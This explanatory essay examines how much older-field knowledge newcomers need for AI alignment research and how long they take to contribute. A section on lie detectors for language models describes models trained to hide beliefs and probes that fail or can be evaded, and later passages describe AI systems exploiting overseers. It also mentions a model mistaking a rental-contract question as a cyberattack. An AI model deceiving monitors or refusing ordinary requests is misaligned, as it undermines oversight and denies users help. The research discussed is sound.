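# The inherited knowledge burden of interdisciplinary alignment research

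## What does it mean for a young field to inherit a burden of knowledge?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe as a mixture of speculative theory about advanced systems, technical research and, increasingly, proposals for governing AI. Alignment is young, but its problems draw on deep learning, mathematics, philosophy, computer security and other subjects, most of them much older. People tend to expect a young field to be easy to enter because there is little to read and the obvious problems are still open. If newcomers to alignment must first learn a good part of the older subjects, they get little of that advantage. Whether alignment is easy to enter therefore depends on how much of those subjects the work requires, and on what "easy" means.

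Alignment research is a young field. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues at length for taking the dangers of highly capable AI seriously, came out in 2014. Dario Amodei and colleagues followed in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, helped set the early technical agenda. In October 2025, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a keynote that Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Its footnote on "early pioneers" lists both works, along with a paper as recent as 2022.

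The field is also small. Irving put the total investment in alignment research at a few thousand person-years, most of it in a handful of approaches. A university with a thousand researchers does that much work in a few years. Headcounts are less certain because people disagree about who counts as part of the field. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, guessed in a 2023 career review that around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson used a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies to conclude that the people trying to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The two figures cover different groups, so they can't be used to measure growth between 2023 and 2026, but both suggest hundreds of people rather than tens of thousands.

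### Why youth should help

The burden of knowledge is what a person must learn before being able to add something new to a field. The phrase comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, whose paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2005) starts from the observations that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge and that the frontier moves. One generation can hand its buildings and machines to the next more or less at once, but each person has to learn what is already known afresh, at a limited rate and in a limited life. Newton wrote of seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants; Jones adds that one first has to climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows. Newcomers can respond by studying for longer or by mastering less and working in teams, and Jones built a formal model of that choice.

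The same reasoning sounds encouraging when applied to a new field. The literature is small, so newcomers can reach the frontier quickly, and problems that a mature field would have solved decades ago are still open. Entry effort is the time and work a newcomer puts in before making a first useful contribution. Yield is how much a trained researcher discovers per year of work. An easy early regime is a period early in a field's life when entry effort is low and yield is high.

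There is decent evidence from physics that researchers can need less training before making major contributions when a field is new. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, calculated the ages at which 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine did their prize-winning work. In physics, the share who had done it by 30 peaked at 31 per cent in 1923, and the share who had done it by 40 peaked at 78 per cent in 1934, during and just after the development of quantum mechanics. By 2000, the share who had done it by 40 had fallen to 19 per cent. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examinations at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, but he produced matrix mechanics at 23.

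Citations in physics moved the same way, and in the 1930s the most-cited papers relied unusually heavily on recent work. Jones and Weinberg also followed individual physicists through their careers and found that established researchers had turned to newer papers too, so the shift was not just due to young people having read less. In a press release, Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011), Weinberg asked how much of a field's old knowledge one needs to make an important contribution to it, and early quantum physicists seem to have needed little.

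These are correlations among a few hundred exceptional people, and Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have found the cause. Theoretical work was also more common in physics at the time, and theorists tend to peak about four years earlier than experimenters, although the shift towards youth appears within both groups. But if Jones and Weinberg's reading is right, young physicists benefited because new physics had made some of the old physics less necessary, not merely because the field was new. Young researchers in a new field that still needs the old knowledge would not get this benefit, and the worry is that alignment is such a field.

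### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument is short.

1. A field is easy early on only if the path to its knowledge frontier is short.
2. Alignment problems need tools and results from older fields.
3. The path to the frontier of alignment therefore runs through those older fields.
4. So youth alone does not make alignment easy to enter.

Nobody seems to have made this argument explicitly for alignment. It combines an idea from economics with the common description of alignment as a field that needs many kinds of expertise. The idea comes from Jones, who argued that newcomers must learn enough to reach the frontier of knowledge, and that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Jones was writing about inventors and economic growth, not about a new discipline assembled from old ones. As an example of the description, Irving thinks that complexity theorists, learning theorists,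 economists, physicists and cognitive scientists may see structure in the problem that its present researchers miss. This supports only a weak form of step 2, because a field can need economists without needing every newcomer to learn economics.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's December 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, comes closest to stating this view in full. Wentworth argues that most newcomers see no way to start on the core problems, while physicists tend to see several, and that the work requires roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. After trying to train people to that level, Wentworth concluded that there is no substitute for "years of technical study". The knowledge need not come with a graduate degree. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree, plus a range of private study that somebody likened to a do-it-yourself doctorate.

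This is one researcher's impression, and Wentworth does not separate "smarts" from technical knowledge. If physicists do well because physics departments select very able people, then longer study would not help anyone else much, and the obstacle would not be a burden of knowledge. The claim also applies only to what Wentworth considers the core problems. Wentworth has nearly the opposite complaint about the rest of the field, that it is too easy to find something to do there.

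### Where the argument is weakest

A parent field is an older discipline whose methods or results alignment uses, such as deep learning or philosophy. The inherited burden is the part of a young field's burden of knowledge that comes from its parent fields rather than its own literature. Its size depends on the needed share, the fraction of a parent field that someone must learn to work on a given alignment problem. The question of how large that share is comes close to Weinberg's question about old knowledge, except that here the old knowledge belongs to another field.

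As a rough sum, let *A* be the time it takes to learn alignment's own literature, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on the time it takes to master each parent field, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the needed shares. Then

total learning time ≈ *A* + *s*₁*T*₁ + *s*₂*T*₂ + …

A field's youth keeps *A* small but doesn't reduce the *T*s, so the time a newcomer needs depends mostly on how much of each parent field they have to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alignment literature takes six months to learn and that each of two parent fields would take four years to master. A newcomer who needs 5 per cent of each parent field is ready in about eleven months, while one who needs 50 per cent takes four and a half years.

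The sum is rough and can be too high or too low. It counts some material twice, since linear algebra learned for deep learning doesn't have to be learned again for the next subject that uses it. It can also understate how long a small share of a subject takes to learn, because the one theorem a problem needs may require two years of other mathematics.

Step 3, in which the newcomer must study the older fields, is therefore the step most open to doubt. Step 1 is close to a definition, and few people in the field would dispute step 2. But a problem can require a tool from an old field without requiring the researcher to learn the whole field, and a small part of it might be enough. The 2022 post *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* makes roughly this argument. It claims that six months to a year is enough to get near the frontier of alignment knowledge, and so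 warns newcomers against spending years on degrees or long reading lists in mathematics and computer science. It recommends learning a short core of mathematics and machine learning very well and picking up the rest as the work requires it.

A reader objected in the comments that useful innovations, especially in new fields, have come from people with years of wide and deep education, and that many important contributors to alignment hold PhDs. The reader added that since nobody is close to solving alignment, nobody knows whether being able to follow the existing research is enough. Neither side offered data, but the last point is a good one. The post measures the distance to the frontier by what alignment researchers have written down so far. If they have not got very deep into the problem, a newcomer could reach the edge of the literature within a year and still lack the knowledge needed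 to advance it.

Quick entries also need careful interpretation because they don't count earlier training. 80,000 Hours reported seeing exceptionally talented people move into AI safety in less than a year, while warning that others might need several years to build up their skills. The fast movers came from other quantitative fields and had already learned part of the inherited knowledge at a university or in an earlier job.

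### Easy to enter, or easy to make progress in

Step 4 concerns how hard it is to enter a field, which is different from how hard it is to discover something once there. Suppose a dig turns up ten thousand clay tablets that nobody has read, in a language that takes six years to learn. A scholar who had learned the language would find something new in almost every crate. If the tablets were instead in plain English and three generations of scholars had already studied them, anyone could start immediately, but few would find anything new.

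The inherited burden affects how much researchers must learn before they can contribute to alignment, but it doesn't determine how much is left to discover. Much of the optimism about alignment's youth concerns the second question. Irving argues that because people have approached alignment from relatively few angles, the chance of finding one that transforms the field may be higher than in a mature discipline. 80,000 Hours made a similar point in 2023, saying that promising new directions keep appearing because the field is very young. Both could be right even if every step of the argument for an inherited burden holds. Irving was also speaking at a conference meant to draw in experts from other fields, who had long since learned what their own fields required.

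A field's youth even makes it slightly harder to enter. Irving concedes that alignment can frustrate researchers who are used to mature disciplines, because its core concepts are fuzzy, its definitions are unfinished, and it is often unclear how a line of research would have any practical effect. 80,000 Hours thought in 2023 that the field was still too new for university courses and told its readers to expect to teach themselves. A thin literature without textbooks can take longer to learn than its page count suggests, so *A* may be small, but not as small as one would hope.

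Yield is also hard to measure, because people have to agree on what counts as a discovery. Wentworth imagines two newcomers fresh from a computer science degree. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She correctly sees that she is making no progress and leaves for technical governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and gets some modest but tangible results. He stays, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks this kind of selection has filled the field with people working on whatever is easy, and that Bob has made no progress on anything that matters. By that standard, Bob entered the field quickly but his yield is about zero. Somebody who regards debate as a serious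 route to alignment would instead see Bob's results as a sign that the field is still at an early stage, when newcomers can make discoveries quickly.

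## What does alignment research draw on, and how much of each field does it need?

"Alignment needs philosophy" could mean that its researchers need a philosophy degree, or that they need an afternoon with one article. How much they need is easier to judge for a particular problem, because one can see which part of the older field a researcher uses.

### The parent fields

Deep learning is the study of neural networks with many layers, which include today's language models. Alignment researchers need it, for instance, to find out whether good behaviour from training carries over to new situations. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled Sparrow, a language model that DeepMind developed around 2022. It mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed free of racism,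 but it readily wrote racist poems. The relevant part of deep learning here is generalisation, or how training on one kind of text changes what a network does with another. People learn much of this by training models, and Irving's own distrust of generalisation comes partly from having done so.

Mathematics supplies theorems, and sometimes solving a problem depends on a single one. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of two AI agents that can read each other's source code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against an equivalent program with different formatting. A better design, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove from the standard Peano axioms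 of arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

Löb's theorem gets them out. Let □φ stand for the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in PA", and let PA ⊢ φ mean that PA does prove φ. The theorem is:

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can verify this, so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ, so the two programs cooperate. No opponent can exploit FairBot, as long as PA proves only true statements about what the programs do.

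The argument is short, but following it requires knowing how Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers, which people usually learn in a logic course. Extending the argument takes more knowledge. A real program can't search for proofs forever, and one of the open problems Levine offers to mathematicians new to AI safety is how long the search must run before two copies cooperate.

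Developers draw on philosophy when they decide what character a model should have. According to Irving, Anthropic leans on virtue ethics, explaining general values to the model and adding a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to humans. This work requires knowing how virtue ethics, which starts from good character, differs from deontology, which starts from duties and rules, and knowing the standard objections to each. For example, rules can conflict or fail to cover a case, and good character may leave it unclear what to do. An undergraduate ethics course covers this material, but Irving thinks nobody knows which approach will still work on a system more capable than its makers.

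Computer security deals with opponents who study a defence to get around it. Alignment has a similar problem whenever a model learns from an overseer weaker than itself. Irving compares this to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong player. Researchers take from security the habit of judging a defence by the worst attack someone could find, not by its average performance.

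Economics matters when people delegate decisions to AI agents that then deal with each other. Levine describes work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on whether people can change their agents' options and incentives so that nobody who delegates ends up worse off, without predicting how the agents will play. The work uses two concepts from introductory microeconomics, the definition of a game and the Pareto improvement, which is a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody.

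Cognitive science bears on any method that relies on human judgement, including debate. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problem's context. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest side to win and fixed all but one. A dishonest debater could give an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the flaw, and then challenge the honest debater to point it out. Irving says there is still no good solution. Barnes needed to know how to run an experiment on human judgement, and the experiments revealed this problem before anyone had written down a theory of it.

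### Testing whether a language model is lying

Some alignment problems require knowledge from several fields at once. For example, building a test for whether a language model is lying takes deep learning, philosophy, statistics and security. With such a test, researchers could ask a model whether it has hidden goals and tell whether its answer was a lie.

The deep learning lies in reading the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and predicts something about the text, in this case whether a reply is a lie. A common version is logistic regression:

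P(lie) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits w and b to replies already labeled "honest" or "lie".

The mathematics of probes is first-year statistics, but choosing the right layer and token takes more knowledge of language models. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) retrained a probe that earlier researchers had trained on bare factual sentences. They used the same sentences set out as a chat, and read the activations at the marker that ends the assistant's turn. On replies from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen truthful reply above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Somebody who knew the mathematics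 but not how chat models format their text could easily have concluded that such probes barely work.

Philosophy supplies the definition of a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines it as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, a model that has learned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It is not lying if it has come to believe the claim or produces the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Earlier researchers may therefore have scored their lie detectors against incorrect labels.

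To get better test cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a belief or a behaviour and checked whether the belief showed up elsewhere. One model was trained to believe that its user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. Across unfamiliar tasks like this, the models showed the hidden belief 60 per cent of the time when built on one base model and 78 per cent when built on its successor. The check treats a belief as something that guides behaviour in many situations, a view with a long history in philosophy. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the check is somewhat circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some way of detecting the lie.

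Role-play makes the definition harder to apply. Suppose a model instructed to act as a conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was staged. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant, and because the user receives the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. Cooney and colleagues warn that role-play can lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case the reply isn't a lie. The two groups use nearly the same definition but could label the same reply differently. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already raised conceptual difficulties with lie detectors, and von Klinski and colleagues see their own experiments as concrete evidence for some of these difficulties.

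Researchers need statistics to find out whether a detector works on lies unlike the ones it learned from. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Their results for three detectors show how much accuracy depends on the type of lie.

| Detector | What it reads | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
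|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. However, the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm the models' hidden beliefs, so the cases they selected favored this detector.

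Confounding is one reason why probes fail. If every lie in the training examples shares some other feature, a probe can learn that feature instead. Von Klinski and colleagues asked a model "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They then compared the answer "(13)", which is correct but ignores the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On tests like this, every earlier probe but one ranked the wrong answers above the right ones most of the time, and the exception had its scores backwards on other tests. The probes had largely learned to detect whether the model followed instructions. The team trained a new probe on data that included examples where following the instruction meant giving the wrong answer, and it made no mistakes on this test. There are probably still confounders that nobody has found. On Gemma 4, a newer model, the Did-You-Lie probe passed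 all three of the team's confounder tests but scored only 0.17 when true and false replies both appeared under a role-play instruction.

Suitable data for such checks can be scarce. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), researchers trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on three others, but only one of their four models had data for all three.

A detector with a high AUROC can also be of little use in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when the threshold allowed them on 1 per cent. If 100 out of 100,000 replies were lies, a detector with an 18.9 per cent catch rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 19 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The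 threshold is also easy to set wrongly. An earlier probe reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in its released code, and the figure was 73.2 per cent after they corrected it.

A security researcher would object that Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detector. They also did not tell the models to keep lies out of their written reasoning, so the detection scores could be too high for a model that adapts. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported in 2025 that using a lie detector during training can make a model honest or teach it to lie in ways the detector misses. Cooney and colleagues propose contests in which a red team builds lying models and a blue team tries to catch them, and they consider training models directly against detectors an important next step.

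This example needs very different amounts of each field. A few articles would cover the philosophy, and a solid introductory course would cover most of the statistics. Deep learning takes more, because the work involves fine-tuning models with 27 billion parameters and extracting their activations. But a field needed in small amounts can matter as much as one needed in depth. If researchers are wrong about what a model believes, their labels are wrong, and a better probe will not fix that. One person can also know enough of each field to do the work. Alan Cooney designed the testbeds, built all the detectors and ran the main experiments, although this doesn't show how long it took to learn the skills.

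### Two syllabuses for theorists

Theoretical alignment has no fixed set of tools, so it is harder to say in advance what a newcomer will need. Wentworth's *Study Guide* is the most ambitious attempt, written for students who want to do fairly theoretical work on what Wentworth calls problems we don't understand. Wentworth reasons that if the tools of one field were enough for such a problem, somebody would already understand it, so students should collect tools from many fields. The first encounter with a subject teaches most of what is useful, namely its questions and tools, and further study adds less and less. Wentworth therefore recommends studying a very wide range of subjects rather than a few in depth.

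Leaving aside high-school basics, the list has 24 core subjects. Nine are foundations such as linear algebra, convex optimisation and microeconomics. The other 15 make up an imaginary degree in alignment, and range from information theory and game theory to biology and statistical mechanics. A further 17 are optional and less relevant to alignment. Wentworth gives no hours. Assume that each subject takes as long as a one-semester university course, which at ten hours a week for fifteen weeks is 150 hours. The core list then takes 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time study at 40 hours a week and 48 weeks a year. The total changes a lot with the assumption:

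| Hours per subject | 24 core subjects | All 41 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,400 | 4,100 |
| 150 | 3,600 | 6,150 |
| 200 | 4,800 | 8,200 |

These sums are rough and could be too high or too low. A few of the subjects are just books, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach* takes less than a semester to read. But Wentworth used three textbooks and two courses to learn linear algebra, then took two more courses in linear systems. Someone with a physics degree would already know most of the foundations. Without those nine subjects, the core list falls to 2,250 hours, or about fourteen months.

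Wentworth tells readers that they "absolutely do not need to study all of this", because each subject adds to the ideas a person can draw on and finishing the list brings no special benefit. One reader still complained that nobody could cover the list in a reasonable time. Another reported four years later that they had studied roughly these subjects and found them very useful for modelling the world, but said it remained to be seen whether this would help them improve it.

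The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment, published a narrower syllabus. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares advises newcomers to learn some basics, such as set theory, computability, logic and probability, and then to study one research topic until they understand it well enough to try contributing. Soares tells readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away", and often assigns only parts of books. For logical uncertainty, the problem of how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet had time to work out, Soares assigns the first few chapters of one probability textbook and four chapters of another as background reading.

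MIRI has only lightly updated the guide since 2015, but a note from 2019 quotes Scott Garrabrant, one of its researchers, who had found the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. This is close to Wentworth's view of diminishing returns. In their guides, however, Soares would next send the student to the open problems of one topic, while Wentworth would send them to another field.

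By the rough sum for learning time, both guides imply that a researcher needs only a small share of each field. If a parent field takes four years to master, 150 hours is about 2 per cent of it. Wentworth's total is large because there are so many fields, and a newcomer can't easily tell in advance which will matter. The core list would take two to four times as long as the six months to a year that *7 traps* allows for getting near the frontier.

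These are the opinions of experienced people rather than measurements. Wentworth observes that alignment researchers give wildly different advice, usually based on the path they took themselves. Nobody seems to have compared people who followed the Study Guide with similar people who didn't. The guides are also about theoretical work. For experimental work on the insides of neural networks, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recommends spending about a month on the basics before starting.

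### What researchers know of each other's fields

If alignment needed a large share of machine learning and vice versa, one would expect researchers on each side to know the other side's basic concepts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. Most were academics. The following shares had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

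| Concept | Share unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what a wiser and better-informed humanity would want.

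Field also found that the safety researchers knew the machine-learning concepts slightly less well than the other experts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. This is weak evidence. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, which was probably only eight people, since the percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people answering that question. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. About 10 per cent of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

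About two in five of these experts were unfamiliar with Markov random fields or empirical risk minimisation, although they had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. If people can work in machine learning without knowing all its standard concepts, alignment researchers can presumably do without some of them too.

Respondents who didn't know a term may still have known the idea behind it. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Many of the others might need only a few minutes to learn the term. The survey measured whether people recognised vocabulary, and a machine-learning researcher who lacks the vocabulary of alignment may still be nearly ready to contribute.

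### A security problem or a search problem?

How much of each field a researcher needs depends on which problem they choose and on how hard alignment is. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving describes two worlds we might be living in. The idea comes from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds that differ in which assumptions about the difficulty of computation are true.

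In the world Irving calls Adversaria, training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what their developers specified and what they intended. If such a system is smarter than its overseers and has any incentive to escape their control, safeguards must hold in the worst case, and one weak point could be fatal. Partial solutions are dangerous because they create false confidence.

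In the other world, Basinland, alignment is hard but nothing is working against the developers. A basin is a region of possible behaviour that training tends to pull a system towards. If developers can get a model close enough to a good basin, automated methods and the AI systems themselves can bring it the rest of the way. Developers can make some mistakes, and several imperfect methods can combine into one that works. Basinland is "not safe, only non-adversarial", so it still needs monitoring and a way to deal with incidents.

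Lie detection would require different knowledge in the two worlds. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors are useful alongside other auditing tools, from a strong hope, that they can justify claims such as 95 per cent confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. In Basinland the weak hope might be enough, and someone with a good grasp of deep learning and statistics could do useful work towards it. In Adversaria, a detector that is right 65 per cent of the time would mostly offer false reassurance. The people building it would need to think like attackers, and probably to know a good deal of cryptography and complexity theory, where researchers have long worked on proving that a defence holds against every opponent of a given strength.

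Irving told 80,000 Hours that either story could be true, and that the answer may depend on how developers train their systems. Experience with deep learning hasn't settled the question. Irving said he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, were already disagreeing in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained on good behaviour would stay good as it grew more capable. Amodei expected that it would, while Irving expected some kind of sudden shift once systems passed human ability, after which none of the existing data would apply. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models generalise better, so Sparrow's racist poems might be a fault of weak models. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve but thought developers were relying on it too much, and said a current Claude model had recently mistaken a question about a rental contract for a cyberattack.

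How much a newcomer needs to learn therefore depends on whether Basinland or Adversaria is closer to the truth, which alignment research has yet to establish. A newcomer who assumes Basinland can skip most of security and start work sooner, but may later find that they needed it. One who prepares for Adversaria may spend years on mathematics they didn't need. Irving suggests favouring methods that would help in either world, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Resolution, the research organisation that Irving co-founded after leaving the UK AI Security Institute, is hedging by starting with work in learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, model personas, agent foundations and philosophy. An organisation can work in several fields at once, but a newcomer deciding what to study this year has to guess which ones they will need.

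## How long do newcomers take to contribute to alignment research?

Estimates of how long newcomers need before they can contribute to alignment research run from a few months to many years, partly because people mean different things by "contribute". The easiest way to contribute is to finish a project chosen by a mentor, where the newcomer runs the experiments and writes them up, but someone more experienced has already decided that the question is worth asking. Leading a project also requires choosing the question and noticing when the work isn't making progress. Founding a new line of research means finding something that other researchers then take up, which most scientists in any field never do.

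The 2022 post *7 traps* allows six months to a year for getting near the frontier. That could be more than enough time to finish a mentor's project but far too little to start a new line of research.

### A timetable for interpretability

In September 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a timetable for newcomers to interpretability. He wants them to learn the bare minimum as fast as they can and pick up everything else by doing research.

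The first stage lasts a month at most and assumes basic Python and some introductory machine learning. The newcomer codes a small language model from scratch and learns a few standard techniques. One is the linear probe, the kind of classifier that many lie detectors use. Another is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the answer. Nanda also suggests an exercise in making a model more cheerful. The newcomer collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, records the model's activations on each, and computes

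v = (average activations on happy prompts) − (average activations on sad prompts).

Adding the vector v to the model's activations while it writes should make its replies happier, and a second language model can score whether it does. Computing v takes only averaging and subtraction, but the newcomer has to know where in the network to add it.

The second stage takes two to four weeks. The newcomer does a series of tiny projects, each lasting one to five days, that need not be original and that the newcomer expects to throw away. After each one, the newcomer spends at least an hour working out what went wrong and what to do differently next time. In the third stage, the projects get longer, and the newcomer starts choosing questions more carefully and publishing the results. Nanda recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping the project after each sprint unless it looks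 really promising. He doesn't say when this stage should end.

Nanda argues that people with a project can see what they need to learn and why it matters, whereas academics new to the field often read papers for months before writing any code. Some skills take much longer to learn because the feedback is slow. A mistake in the code may show up within minutes, but it can take months to find out that a question wasn't worth asking. Nanda therefore tells newcomers to practise the skills with fast feedback first and to rely on others' judgement about what to study, for instance by extending an existing paper or taking a problem from a mentor. Newcomers who follow this advice start their first project quickly because they put off learning much of what they would need to lead one.

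The first two stages of Nanda's preparation take 240 to 320 hours, counting a month as four 40-hour weeks. That is 7 to 9 per cent of the time needed for John Wentworth's core syllabus for theorists, which came to about 3,600 hours on the earlier estimate. A twelve-week first project brings the total to 720 to 800 hours. An interpretability newcomer could therefore finish a project in four to five months, when a theorist who started on the same day would be less than a quarter of the way through the syllabus.

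The comparison exaggerates how much shorter Nanda's route is, because he assumes some machine learning while Wentworth's list starts from the foundations. Leaving out the foundations reduces Wentworth's list to 2,250 hours, and Nanda's preparation is 11 to 14 per cent of that. The two routes also prepare people for different work. Nanda's newcomers will run experiments on existing models, while Wentworth's students are preparing for problems that nobody knows how to approach. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of tutorials, the experiments need few resources and the results come quickly.

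### What fellows achieve

The best data on newcomers come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46 per cent, replied. Of these, 40 per cent had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40 per cent a master's and 20 per cent a PhD. Since starting the programme, 68 per cent had published alignment research, most commonly a post on the LessWrong forum. Alumni with nothing to report may have been less likely to reply. If no non-respondents had published, the true share would be 31 per cent.

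A later analysis, MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), avoids some of this problem by tracking publications instead of asking alumni about them. It lists two groups for most cohorts, apparently separating fellows who stayed for an extension from those who didn't. Combining the groups gives these figures:

| Cohort | Fellows tracked | Published at least once |
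|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 51 | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 14% |

The winter 2026 fellows had had only about six months to publish, and the summer 2025 fellows just under a year. The cohorts may differ in other ways, but taken at face value, the figures suggest that a typical fellow first publishes six months to a year after starting. This is longer than the twelve-week project in the calculation above because papers take time to write and release. Some people are much faster. Nanda says the fellows he mentors, who are often completely new to interpretability, can publish at a top conference within a few months.

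Anthropic runs a similar programme, in which mentors pitch project ideas and fellows spend four months on the one they choose. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published work from their fellowship. In an older advertisement, Anthropic said that over 80 per cent had produced papers. Newer fellows may be doing worse, but the figure could also be lower because recent cohorts' papers are not out yet, or because not every paper produced is published.

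These figures mostly reflect fellows finishing projects that a mentor proposed or helped choose. They don't show how many fellows could have found a good question alone, and a fellow can be one of many authors on a paper without leading any of the research.

According to *Applying to MATS* (2026), most fellows settle on a project with their mentor in the first weeks of the twelve-week programme. About 75 per cent then stay for a further six to twelve months, during which MATS expects them to work with high autonomy. Who can stay depends on mentors' endorsements and a blind review of each fellow's work. A fellow who completes both phases spends nine to fifteen months in the programme, close to the six months to a year given in the 2022 post. However, MATS's expectation of autonomy is weaker evidence than a record of which fellows chose their own questions.

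Around 10 per cent of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or research team. This is the closest figure to a measure of how many newcomers start new lines of research, but it is a poor substitute because a new organisation can spend years on someone else's idea, and a person can open up a new topic without founding anything.

Getting a job in the field does not show that a newcomer has become a capable researcher, because a fellowship also serves as a credential. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. When it surveyed alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor.

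### Three papers with newcomers in the lead

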